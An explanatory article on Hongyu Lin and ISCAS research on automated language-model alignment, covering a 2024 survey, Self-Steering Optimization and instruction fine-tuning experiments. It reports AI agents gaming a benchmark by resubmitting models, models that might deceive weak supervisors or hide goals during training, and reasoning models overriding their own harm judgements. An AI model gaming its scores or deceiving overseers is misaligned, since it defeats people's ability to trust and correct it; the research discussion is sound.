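# Hongyu Lin and the ISCAS research on automated alignment of language models

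## Hongyu Lin and the 2024 survey of automated alignment

Hongyu Lin (林鸿宇) researches natural language processing at the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory of the Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS), in Beijing. He completed a bachelor's degree at Xiamen University in 2015 and a doctorate at ISCAS in 2020. His staff page at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences lists his title as specially appointed associate researcher (特聘岗位副研究员), but the newest papers there are from 2024, so the title may have changed.

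His early papers deal with information extraction, which turns text into structured records of people, places and events. In *Text2Event* (2021), Yaojie Lu, Lin and colleagues had a model generate the whole event record directly from the text. In 2023 Jie Lou, Lu, Lin and others proposed a single method for many extraction tasks, under the name universal information extraction. Since then he has worked mostly on large language models. His ACL Anthology author page now also includes safety work, such as a 2026 study of "self-jailbreak", in which a reasoning model identifies a request as harmful but overrides that judgement in later steps.

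The *Hongyu Lin* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, mixes his papers with those of namesakes who work on evolutionary optimisation and on compilers. His two broadest papers on alignment can safely be attributed to him because both include the ISCAS e-mail address listed on his staff page. Chinese-language searches found no talk or interview by Lin on alignment or AI risk, so his views have to be inferred from papers he wrote with others.

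### How developers train a language model

Those papers concern the later stages of building a chatbot. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly.

Instruction fine-tuning (IFT) trains a model further on pairs of instructions and answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the tokens now come from the kind of answers a user would want.

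A further stage uses preference pairs. Each pair has one query and two answers, the better labelled "chosen" and the worse "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model on the pairs. In the usual form, the Bradley-Terry model, each answer gets a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of preference, and a lead of three points about 95%. The model being trained, called the policy model, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

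All training after pretraining is called post-training. In the classic approach, people create the data for it by writing example answers and marking which of two answers is better.

### Why human labelling runs out

*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) surveys what could replace human labellers. It appeared in June 2024, with Lin and Bowen Yu of Alibaba as corresponding authors. Cao, Lu and colleagues use "automated alignment" to mean training a model to behave as people want with as little human labelling as possible. The central problem is to find another alignment signal, meaning a source of information about which behaviour is better.

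Human labelling is expensive, and Cao and colleagues give two reasons why it would fail even for a developer who could afford it. First, people can no longer reliably write better answers than the model, so the model learns less from each human example, and annotators good enough to help become harder to find. Second, when annotators can't check an answer, the label "better" stops reflecting what they actually want.

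The evidence for the first reason is narrower than the claim, because the comparisons the survey cites are between models and ordinary annotators. Specialists could still have written useful answers in 2024, though hiring them would have been expensive. The second reason is more serious, because a preference pair with swapped labels looks like any other pair, and a reward model will learn from it just as readily.

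### Four sources of alignment signal

Cao and colleagues sort the substitutes for human labels by where the signal comes from: the model itself, another model it imitates, another model that assesses it, or an environment it acts in.

The first source is inductive bias, an old machine learning term for the assumptions that guide what a learner concludes from its data. Methods of this kind take queries and the model's own outputs, and use a good deal of extra computation to produce answers or preference pairs better than the model's usual first attempt. These serve as new training data. The survey covers five such assumptions.

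The first is that a model's uncertainty is evidence of whether it is right. In a calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the answers assigned 70% probability are correct, and pretrained models can come close to this with suitable prompts. How often a model repeats an answer over several attempts is similar evidence, and a method called Self-Consistency uses it by choosing the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. Over five independent attempts, the majority is right with probability 10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵, or about 0.68. Over 25 independent attempts, it is right about 85% of the time. Developers can then fine-tune the model on the reasoning behind the winning answers, so that a single attempt comes closer to the accuracy of the vote.

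The arithmetic also runs the other way. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote succeeds with probability 0.32 over five attempts and 0.15 over 25, and training on the winners entrenches the mistake. (With many possible wrong answers the right one only has to be the most common, so 40% may be enough.)

The second assumption is that a model can judge, criticise and revise its own answers. In Self-Rewarding (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the model scores its answers on a five-point scale. The scores yield preference pairs, DPO trains the model on them, and the cycle repeats. Cao and colleagues note that some reported gains from self-criticism may come from a stronger model or from correct answers the experimenters supplied.

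The third is in-context learning. A few sample conversations in the prompt can often make a model that has only been pretrained act somewhat like an assistant. Developers can then use context distillation to train the model to give the same answers without the samples. But nobody understands in-context learning well, and distillation may amplify any biases it carries.

The fourth assumption is that hard tasks can be split into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2018 in which copies of a model solve the parts of a problem and a merging step combines their results. The model then trains on the combined result so that it can solve larger problems in the next round. This could let models learn tasks too long for people to supervise directly, such as summarising a book. The scheme fails if splitting the problem is itself the hard part, or if small errors accumulate across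 the parts.

Self-play, the fifth, sets models against each other. One version pairs a generator of answers with a discriminator that grades them; if the discriminator stays fixed, the generator learns to exploit its weaknesses. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than either. Cao and colleagues compare this with a game of Go, where an amateur who couldn't follow the middle of the game can still read the final board. They cite experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful conclusions, but also warn that adversarial training may produce more deceptive and persuasive agents.

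All five rely on abilities the model already has, but the survey reports several studies showing that training for helpfulness damages calibration. Refusals replace some low-confidence answers, and the model's confidence about the format of a reply carries over to its content. Repeated self-training makes this worse, since the model keeps learning from answers it already thought likely. An overconfident model gives nearly the same answer every time, so taking a vote among its answers adds little. Poor calibration also undermines self-judgement, which Cao and colleagues think works only if the model is calibrated. Yet helpfulness training is also what made the model a usable judge. They suggest sampling with more randomness and filtering the model's own labels before reuse, but neither removes this conflict.

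Behaviour imitation, the second source, uses instructions and an already aligned teacher model to produce answers or preference pairs that the target model learns from. Peng and colleagues (2023), for instance, had GPT-4 answer the instructions in an existing dataset, Alpaca, and trained a LLaMA model on the answers. The target model picks up the teacher's biases along with its skills, and the teacher limits how well aligned the target model can become. Some researchers have therefore tried weak-to-strong alignment, in which the weaker model is the teacher, though most such methods still need a well-aligned weak model.

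With model feedback, the target model writes its own answers and a second model assesses them with a score, a verdict of right or wrong, or a written critique. Lee and colleagues (2023) had a language model label the preference pairs from which a reward model learns, and matched or beat RLHF with human labels. In mathematics a verifier can check the final result, but a correct result may rest on a faulty step, so some researchers train verifiers on each step instead. To avoid labelling steps by hand, they let the model complete the solution many times from a given step and count how often it ends correctly. The weakness of model feedback is over-optimisation. If training pushes the target model too hard towards a high score, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

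With environment feedback, a model learns from the consequences of its actions instead of an assessor's judgments. In CodeRL (2022), Le and colleagues ran programs written by the model against unit tests, trained a critic on the results and used the critic in reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues also count simulated societies, robots in virtual rooms and public consultations on how AI should behave as environments. Their main concern is that these settings differ from the real world. Simulations treat social norms as fixed, and the consultations had reached a few thousand people at most.

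Unlike the other signals, a unit test does not depend on any model's opinion, although it covers only what its writer thought to test. The four sources overlap. For example, the survey lists Constitutional AI, in which a model picks the answer that better follows a written principle, under self-judgement, model feedback and environment feedback. People wrote those principles, so "automated" here means that people set the rules instead of labelling individual answers.

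### Three questions about why it works

Most of the survey catalogues methods, but near the end Cao and colleagues ask why they work, starting with what alignment changes in a model. The studies they review mostly suggest that a pretrained model already has the relevant abilities and that alignment selects the style in which it uses them. When researchers compared token probabilities before and after alignment, the probabilities of stylistic words shifted much more than those of words that carry facts. The ISCAS group's own experiments on instruction fine-tuning support this. But training on medical or other specialist material improves performance in that field, and Cao and colleagues leave open what happens in coding and mathematics.

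Their second question is why a model's feedback on itself helps, and they report that researchers disagree. Some think models can recognise a good answer that they fail to produce. Others treat self-assessment as a by-product of following instructions, and have shown the two abilities improving together. A third group doubts that models can really assess themselves. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that self-correction sometimes lowered performance on reasoning tasks, and models used as judges tend to favour long answers, answers in a certain position and their own answers.

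A simple example shows how the sceptics' result can arise. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, and revision repairs 10 of the 40 wrong answers but spoils 12 of the 60 right ones, accuracy drops from 60% to 58%, even though the model fixed a quarter of its mistakes. Revision raises accuracy only when it repairs more answers than it spoils, and Cao and colleagues found no thorough account of when this happens.

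Their third question is how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, adding a term to the training objective that let GPT-4 remain confident in predictions that differed from those labels. The fine-tuned model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Other groups obtained broad changes in behaviour from a short list of principles, or good performance on hard problems after training on easy ones. Cao and colleagues attribute these results to the ability of large pretrained models to generalise from limited supervision. This does little to explain the results, and they concede that nobody knows why these models generalise so much better than earlier ones, or where the generalisation stops.

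### What the survey means by alignment

The survey uses "alignment" in more than one sense. In the introduction, it has its usual meaning of shaping a model's behaviour to fit human intentions and values. A footnote to the discussion of inductive bias uses it much more narrowly. There the authors expect the model to keep improving its helpfulness, and alignment refers to "the post training process rather than steering the models". The methods in the survey mostly fit this narrower sense, which includes taking a majority vote on arithmetic problems, although that has little to do with human values.

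*Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Peking University, starts from nearly the same definition as the automated alignment survey. But it ties failures of alignment to the risk of human extinction and names four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Interpretability and controllability have no counterpart among the automated alignment survey's four sources of signal, which all concern how to get better outputs.

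The taxonomy has no place for methods that would detect a model that gives good answers during training while pursuing something else. This is a large omission for readers who take alignment to mean preventing harmful goals. Votes, reward models and unit tests all assess a model's output, so such a model would pass all three, and its good marks would reinforce whatever was producing the answers. Cao and colleagues do touch on the danger when they cite a finding that strong students may deceive weak teachers to earn reward, and they welcome outside testing of highly capable agents.

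They also write that "the necessity for human oversight remains crucial", so that systems stay within ethical and social bounds. This is hard to reconcile with their second reason for automating, because if people can no longer judge a model's answers, it is unclear what an overseer would check. In their conclusion, they imagine models doing alignment research while people evaluate the proposals, which would require the same ability to judge that they say people are losing. The survey's best candidates for solving this problem are debate and task decomposition, which both aim to replace a judgement people cannot make with one they can, though there was still little evidence for either in 2024.

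### Verifier engineering

*Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, November 2024), with Lin as one of four corresponding authors, emphasises capability even more clearly. It presents "verifier engineering" as a step towards artificial general intelligence. The search stage samples candidate answers, the verify stage checks them with automated tools such as reward models, code interpreters or fixed rules, and the feedback stage uses the results to train the model or to steer its output while it runs. Older methods fit the same scheme. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on one given answer, DPO compares two, and RLHF samples new ones and scores them.

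For safety, Guan and colleagues note that a paraphrase often gets past a keyword filter, while a trained classifier is more flexible but less certain, and they recommend combining verifiers. They cite learning theory to argue that several weak verifiers can together form a reliable one. As with the majority vote, this holds only if the verifiers tend to err on different answers, and language models trained on much the same text may not. Guan and colleagues also report only weak correlations between verifiers' evaluation scores and the performance of the models trained with them. They classify the group's own Self-Steering Optimization as preference learning with a rule-based verifier.

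## Self-Steering Optimization: preference data made by the model itself

Self-Steering Optimization (SSO) is the group's method for making preference pairs without human labellers. Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024), with Lin as third author, introduced it in October 2024 in *Aligning Large Language Models via Self-Steering Optimization*. They changed the method a good deal before publishing it as *Self-Steering Optimization* in the Findings of ACL 2025 (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

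Self-Steering Optimization builds on a simple way to make preference data. A model gets the same query twice, once with an instruction to answer well (a good principle) and once with an instruction to answer badly (a bad principle). The first answer should be better, so nobody has to compare the two. Xiang and colleagues see two problems with this method. As training goes on, the two answers get harder to tell apart in quality, so the labels become less accurate. The extra instruction can also produce answers that the model would never give to the query alone, while preference training works better on on-policy data, meaning answers that the policy model is likely to produce.

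One of their examples is a request to put some similes in order. The good principle is to give the final ordered list and any context that would help the user, while the bad principle is to ignore the request, reply with something generic and leave the user confused. A chatbot hardly ever ignores a request to sort a list, so learning to avoid that answer does little to correct its real mistakes, such as putting two similes the wrong way round.

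### How DPO learns from a pair

The formula for DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows why this matters. DPO compares the policy model with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model. The log-ratio of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the policy model divided by its probability under the reference model. Subtracting the rejected answer's log-ratio from the chosen answer's gives a margin *m*, and the loss for the pair is

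loss = −log σ(β·m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with β times the log-ratio in place of a reward model's score. Xiang and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin *m* is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. When *m* reaches 5, the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Training can reach a margin of 5 by making the chosen answer about 148 times more likely or the rejected answer about 148 times less likely. If the model would never have written the rejected answer, the second method lowers the loss but changes almost nothing users see. The probabilities can be tiny. A 50-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 is about 16 billion times more likely than one whose tokens each have probability 0.5.

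Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues (2023), uses the same margin, m, but penalises deviation from a fixed target, with a loss of (m − 1/(2β))². The first version of SSO sets β to 0.2, which gives a target of 2.5. The loss rises again as the margin grows wider than that, whereas under DPO a wider margin always lowers the loss, though by less and less.

### The four steps

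In the revised version, a language model first writes the principles. It gets a template with three worked examples and writes a good and a bad guideline for each new query. In one example, the user asks for English swear words. The good guideline is to decline politely, and the bad one is to supply a full list.

Next, the policy model generates three answers: y⁺ for the query with the good principle attached (x⁺), y⁻ for the query with the bad principle attached (x⁻), and yᵒ for the plain query (x).

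The third step trains a data generator, built from the policy model itself, on two losses:

L⁺ = Base(x⁺, y⁺, y⁻) + γ·SFT(x⁺, y⁺)

L⁻ = Base(x⁻, yᵒ, y⁺) + γ·SFT(x⁻, yᵒ)

Base(prompt, chosen, rejected) is a preference loss such as DPO. SFT is ordinary next-token training on a single answer, and γ sets its weight. The SFT term compensates for a weakness in DPO, which can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected answers while making both less likely.

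L⁺ teaches the generator to follow the good principle. Its counterpart for the bad principle treats yᵒ as the chosen answer, so the generator learns to respond to that principle with something close to its ordinary answer. For the similes, that might be a real attempt at the list with a muddled order. Xiang and colleagues first considered using y⁻ as the chosen answer, but dropped the idea because it would train in a backdoor that let anyone with the right prompt get the model to produce poisonous text. Using yᵒ also has a drawback, because on an easy query the ordinary answer may be as good as the guided one, and then the label "rejected" means very little.

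In the last step the generator supplies the pairs and the policy model trains on them.

The 2024 version had no separate generator. It added the same two comparisons, without the SFT terms, to the policy model's loss with a weight of 0.1. It also multiplied the total by a factor that falls as the chosen and rejected answers become more probable, so training pushed their probabilities up. For this version, Xiang and colleagues wrote the principles by hand for seven features, such as safety, logicality and conciseness, and the policy model selected the features relevant to each query.

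### What the tables show

The main test is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with a reference model's answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. In the revised version, SSO raised this figure from 20.6 to 35.0 for a Llama3-8B model that had only been through instruction fine-tuning, and from 20.1 to 43.0 for a similar Qwen2-7B model. The plain principle method reached 29.5 and 37.7, so it accounted for most of the improvement, and SSO's additions raised the win rate by a little over five points on each model.

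The 2024 experiments ran for three rounds, each on a different third of the queries in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B model started with a win rate of 6.4 and an average answer length of 967.

| Training data (Llama3.1-8B, IPO) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Answer length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback labels | 9.9 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 1,185 |
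| Plain principle method | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 | 9,160 |
| SSO | 10.2 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 2,274 |

The plain method scored higher for two rounds, but then the model collapsed into giving extremely long answers. SSO avoided the collapse, though its answers also more than doubled in length and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 62.9 to 60.4. Qwen2-7B did not collapse under either method, and SSO finished at 17.3 against 16.9 for the plain method. The early evidence for SSO was therefore mostly that it kept one model from collapsing in the third round.

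Knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed. After three rounds, Llama3.1-8B's score had fallen from 37.6 to 37.5 on MMLU Pro, a broad knowledge test, and was unchanged at 20.6 on the MATH benchmark. Xiang and colleagues expected little change in knowledge from so little data.

Xiang and colleagues' 2024 ablation on Qwen2-7B-Instruct removed two parts of the method, first separately and then together. Full SSO scored 36.18 on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.07 without the probability weight and 36.03 without the two extra comparisons. These drops are too small to be significant on 805 questions, although the paper calls them significant. Removing both parts lowered the score to 30.70, below the untrained model's 33.24, so either part alone seems to be enough to protect the win rate. The weight also shortened answers, from an average length of 4,512 without it to 2,789 with it.

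### Outside help and unstable comparisons

Xiang and colleagues present SSO as working without human annotation or external models. But in the main runs of the revised version, the principles were written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an already aligned model about ten times the size of the ones being trained. The policy model still writes every answer, so the method differs from copying a teacher. However, the larger model's principles define what counts as a good answer to each query, so SSO no longer fits neatly under inductive bias, where its authors place it among the survey's four signal sources.

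The "annotated data" in this comparison is UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. When SSO beats UltraFeedback, that doesn't show how it would compare with human labels.

SSO's lead over UltraFeedback is also unstable. When Xiang and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO in the revised version, the lead shrank to 51.4 against 48.1, and on Qwen2-7B-Instruct UltraFeedback scored higher, with 30.9 to SSO's 28.4. The 2024 version had also used IPO on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but there SSO won by 36.2 to 19.3. Since the ranking flipped between two versions of the same project, it probably depends a lot on training settings.

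The reward model results have a similar problem. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. In the revised version, adding SSO's pairs to Skywork, an existing preference dataset, raised the average from 84.5 to 86.3. The improvement came from reasoning, while the safety score fell from 88.2 to 86.6. In 2024 the same kind of addition had raised the average from 90.8 to 91.7 and safety from 90.1 to 92.6. The average rose both times, but the safety results conflict, so there is no good reason to expect SSO data to make a reward model better at judging safety.

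In 2024, Xiang and colleagues checked the labels directly using GPT-4o. After filtering, its judgments matched the labels on 80.5% of the pairs in their offline dataset, were uncertain on roughly 17%, and contradicted the labels on 2%. The data were clean by GPT-4o's standards, but such a check can miss contestable judgments built into the template, such as its swear-word example. Many people would think a list of swear words is a fine answer to someone who asks for one, and Xiang and colleagues settled that question when they wrote the template.

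### What people still supply

The group later turned this line of work into an open-source toolkit, *AutoAlign* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which covers the whole process from generating instructions to training, testing and deploying the model. One of its methods for generating instructions gives an aligned model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model then writes a plausible user request.

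Lu and colleagues tested the toolkit by reproducing three known methods. Constitutional AI raised a Mistral model's safety score on SALAD-Bench from 0.54 to 0.86. People supplied the principles and a set of queries likely to provoke harmful answers. A variant of RLCD, one of the principle-based methods that SSO builds on, raised Qwen2-7B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, from 5.03 to 7.29. Training on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by a teacher model, gave 7.34, so the model's own contrasting answers were almost as useful as a teacher's. Qwen's official instruction-tuned model scored 8.15.

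The third reproduction, Self-Rewarding, is the least encouraging. Lu and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B on 3,200 human conversations, then on 1,500 examples with human ratings so that it could grade answers. Training on the ratings raised its exact agreement with human graders from 5.08% to 28.44%. Two further rounds of learning from its own grades did not improve this agreement, which ended at 27.87%, and raised its MT-Bench score only from 5.48 to 5.58.

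*Cheems* tests more directly whether a model's preferences can substitute for people's. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), including Lin, built a benchmark and a training set for Chinese reward models. For the benchmark, annotators compared five answers to each of 2,492 prompts, three answers at a time. When their judgments formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), an algorithm merged the answers involved into a tie. The training set has about 332,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o and about 38,000 labelled by people.

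A reward model trained on the GPT-4o labels scored 0.549 overall, an average of two measures of agreement with the human rankings. One trained on the human labels scored 0.647 with about a ninth as many comparisons. Wen and colleagues then used the human-trained model to filter the GPT-4o labels. A model trained on the filtered labels, with a correction for answer length, scored 0.634, and adding the human labels raised the score to 0.657.

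The human-trained model had an advantage on this benchmark because annotators labelled its training data under the same procedure. But it also scored higher on the English RewardBench, 0.897 against 0.822, where that advantage should mostly disappear. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might well label Chinese preferences better. For 2025, though, the result is strong evidence that a modest amount of human labelling helped far more than its size suggested, partly because it could be used to clean up the machine labels.

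In *Cheems*, Wen and colleagues also tested how well several benchmarks predicted which reward models would pick answers that people liked. Benchmarks with GPT-4o labels predicted this less well than the same benchmarks with human labels. GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval comparisons behind SSO's 2024 win rates, so those rates may overstate the improvement a person would notice.

Good judgement in a model may not be enough in any case, as the self-jailbreak study on Lin's ACL Anthology page found.

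### Handing over the research as well

SSO automates the creation of preference data, but people still design the training method. By August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators had used AI agents to design the methods too (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Each team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy or giving in to jailbreaks, in a small open model. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

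The rules barred the agents from using answers that they or any larger model had written. Like SSO, most of their methods (74%) used the target model's own outputs. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which there were human ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the result as evidence that agents can produce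 many promising methods.

This is much better evidence for self-generated training data than SSO's own tables. It also shows that such data needs external checks. People chose the failures and three to five benchmarks for each, and an agent scored zero if any of those benchmarks failed to improve. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Some agents cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these attempts, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to hide them.

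Many questions in alignment have no such benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, and that automated work on them will contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Even if no agent sabotaged the work, developers would then be confident that a model was aligned when it was not. This extends the survey's concern about human labels from single answers to whole research results.

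*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one of these harder skills by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Across 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 picked the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have been barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that the researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time, even after discussion and after dropping the pairs on which people had no strong view. Cao and colleagues had imagined models doing the research while people judged the proposals. These results suggest that people were still better judges than models in August 2026, though not reliable ones.

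## Whether instruction fine-tuning teaches a model new facts

Self-Steering Optimization trains a model mostly on its own answers, which can't contain facts the model lacks. This doesn't matter if alignment works by drawing out existing knowledge, as most studies in the 2024 survey suggest. The group's main evidence for this view is from instruction fine-tuning experiments, which depend on measuring what a model knows before training.

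### Measuring what a model knows

In early tests of what facts a language model held, researchers gave BERT, which predicts missing words, a sentence such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___" and checked the word it filled in. Petroni and colleagues concluded from such tests in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) that the large version of BERT held facts about as well as a database that software had extracted from text.

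Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, traced much of this success to the wording of the prompts. In LAMA, the standard test set, a few answers are very common. They built a second set in which every answer to a given type of question occurs equally often, and BERT's accuracy fell from 30.36% to 16.47%. BERT's five most common predictions covered 52% of the new questions, while the five most common correct answers covered less than 8%. Hiding the name of the person or place often changed the pattern of predictions very little. On questions about where someone worked, the prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.25% and "x used to work in y" only 11.01%, because the first prompt happened to bring up cities that were common among the answers.

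Putting ten solved examples before the question raised accuracy on LAMA to 36.23%. The examples mostly helped BERT identify what kind of word belonged in the gap. Among candidates of the right kind, such as cities, the correct one rose in BERT's ranking in 33% of cases and fell in 31%, which is close to chance.

A year later Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, extended the criticism to GPT-2 and BART and named three biases. Prompt preference bias comes from the phrasing. BERT's score on questions about which languages people speak ranged from 3.90% to 65.44% across equivalent prompts. Instance verbalization bias comes from the name used for an entity. BERT gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". Sample disparity bias comes from the pretraining text. BERT had been trained on Wikipedia, which overlaps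 with LAMA, but GPT-2 had not. After further training on the relevant Wikipedia passages, the smallest GPT-2's score rose from 16.88% to 26.82%, while the smaller BERT's rose only from 37.13% to 40.15%. Cao and colleagues recommended averaging over many phrasings and names, which made model rankings much more stable.

### One question in three training sets

In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured what a pretrained model already knows because instruction fine-tuning might teach it new facts, or might teach it a way of answering that lets it use facts it already has. They used in-context probing, which gives the pretrained model five solved multiple-choice questions followed by the one being tested. If the model's confidence in the option it picks is above 0.5, that option counts as its parameter knowledge.

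Suppose the question is which vitamin the body needs to make clotting factors, with vitamins C, D, E and K as the options. If the model picks vitamin K, the question and that answer go into the harmonious set, which holds correct facts the model already has. If it picks vitamin C instead, the question goes into two other sets. The incompatible set pairs it with the correct answer, vitamin K. The self-aligning set pairs it with the model's own answer, vitamin C, so every exam answer in that set is wrong.

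Ren and colleagues built these sets separately for each of four subjects (medicine, history, engineering and jurisprudence) and each of four pretrained models (LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B). The three sets for a given model and subject were equal in size, between 534 and 2,518 examples. Each answer came with an explanation, and they added an equal amount of general instruction data to keep the training closer to normal practice. After three passes through the data, they tested the models on held-out questions from the same source (the homogeneous test), questions on the same subject from the exam benchmark MMLU (in-domain), and MMLU questions on other subjects (out-of-domain).

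Harmonious training came first in 46 of the 48 comparisons. More surprisingly, training on the wrong answers usually beat training on the right ones. The self-aligning models led the incompatible ones by an average of 5.25 points on the homogeneous test, 9.78 in-domain and 6.97 out-of-domain. The in-domain history results show the pattern clearly:

| Accuracy on MMLU history (%) | Harmonious | Self-aligning | Incompatible |
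|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 54.30 | 46.02 | 31.08 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 68.28 | 64.09 | 46.13 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 82.37 | 81.29 | 71.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.74 | 50.11 | 29.35 |

Training on the correct answers left Mistral-7B barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Self-aligning training scored lower in three of the 48 comparisons: LLaMA-2-7B on in-domain engineering (by 4.82 points) and homogeneous jurisprudence (0.80), and LLaMA-2-13B on homogeneous medicine (1.64). The jurisprudence gap is two questions out of 250.

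In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write out the fact behind each incompatible question and added that text to the training prompt, so the model could take the fact from the prompt instead of having to learn it. On tests whose prompts did not include such facts, average accuracy rose from 32.48% to 40.65% for LLaMA-2-7B, from 36.37% to 45.84% for LLaMA-2-13B and from 37.91% to 41.89% for Mistral-7B.

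A mixture of self-aligning and incompatible examples usually did best, in proportions that varied with the model and the subject. This suggests that agreement with prior knowledge isn't all that matters, since the purely self-aligning set would otherwise have beaten any mixture.

Ren and colleagues therefore looked at the trained models instead of the data. For each of 96 fine-tuned models, they compared how it ranked the options in each test question with how the base model ranked them under the probe. They then correlated the agreement between the rankings with the fine-tuned models' final accuracy, after correcting for the base model's accuracy. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.82 for Mistral-7B and 0.56 to 0.87 for LLaMA-2-13B, depending on the test. For LLaMA-2-7B it was only 0.19 to 0.27 and not statistically significant. They conclude that the essence of effective instruction fine-tuning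 is keeping the model's knowledge unchanged.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The harmonious result is weak evidence by itself, because questions the model already gets right may be easier or better written. The self-aligning comparison removes that problem by using identical questions in both sets, but it introduces another difference. The base model wrote the explanations for its own wrong answers, while the explanations for the correct ones came from GPT-3.5 or, in medicine, from the source dataset. The self-aligning text was therefore closer to what the model would have written, and that alone might have made training less disruptive. The second experiment doesn't settle this, because its answer template omits the explanation, so the model is no longer trained to write GPT-3.5's text.

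The multiple-choice format may explain the damage more simply. In the incompatible set, the model's first choice is always wrong, so the model can lower its training loss by learning to avoid that choice, without learning any medicine. Doing so would hurt it in every subject. A base model that gets 60 of 100 questions right would get at most 40 if it always avoided its first choice. Supplying the fact in the prompt would remove the need to learn this behaviour. Ren and colleagues do not rule out this explanation. Questions with a mistaken answer key would also end up in the incompatible set, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

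The correlation across the 96 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because any training that disturbs answers without teaching much will produce a correlation between stability and accuracy, whatever the mechanism. If 20 of the same base model's 100 answers are changed at random, it loses about 12 correct answers and gains two or three, so accuracy falls to about 51%. A second measure of drift also fits the conclusion poorly. For LLaMA-2-13B, the gap between the probabilities assigned before and after training (the KL divergence) was 0.68 with self-aligning data and 0.34 with incompatible data, yet the self-aligning models scored much higher on most tests. The authors' explanation is that self-aligning data makes the model overconfident, which would change the probabilities but preserve the ranking of the options. In that case, "consistency" has to mean the ranking alone.

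The probe is also of a kind the group had criticised. Listing the options tells the model what kind of answer to give, which removes the problem Cao and colleagues found with solved examples in 2021. The probe is still sensitive to phrasing and to the choice of examples, and the confidence threshold only partly compensates. However, a noisy probe would put some questions in the wrong set, which would more likely shrink the differences between sets than create them.

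The narrower result that remains is that a short course of fine-tuning on answers that contradict a model's confident choices can do serious harm, even when those answers are correct. This does not prove that a weak model can guide a stronger one, although Ren and colleagues write that their conclusion "proves" it. The wrong answers in the self-aligning set were the trained model's own, whereas a weaker teacher would make different mistakes, many of them on questions the stronger model gets right. Those labels would be both wrong and in conflict with the model's knowledge, and none of the three sets contains such labels.

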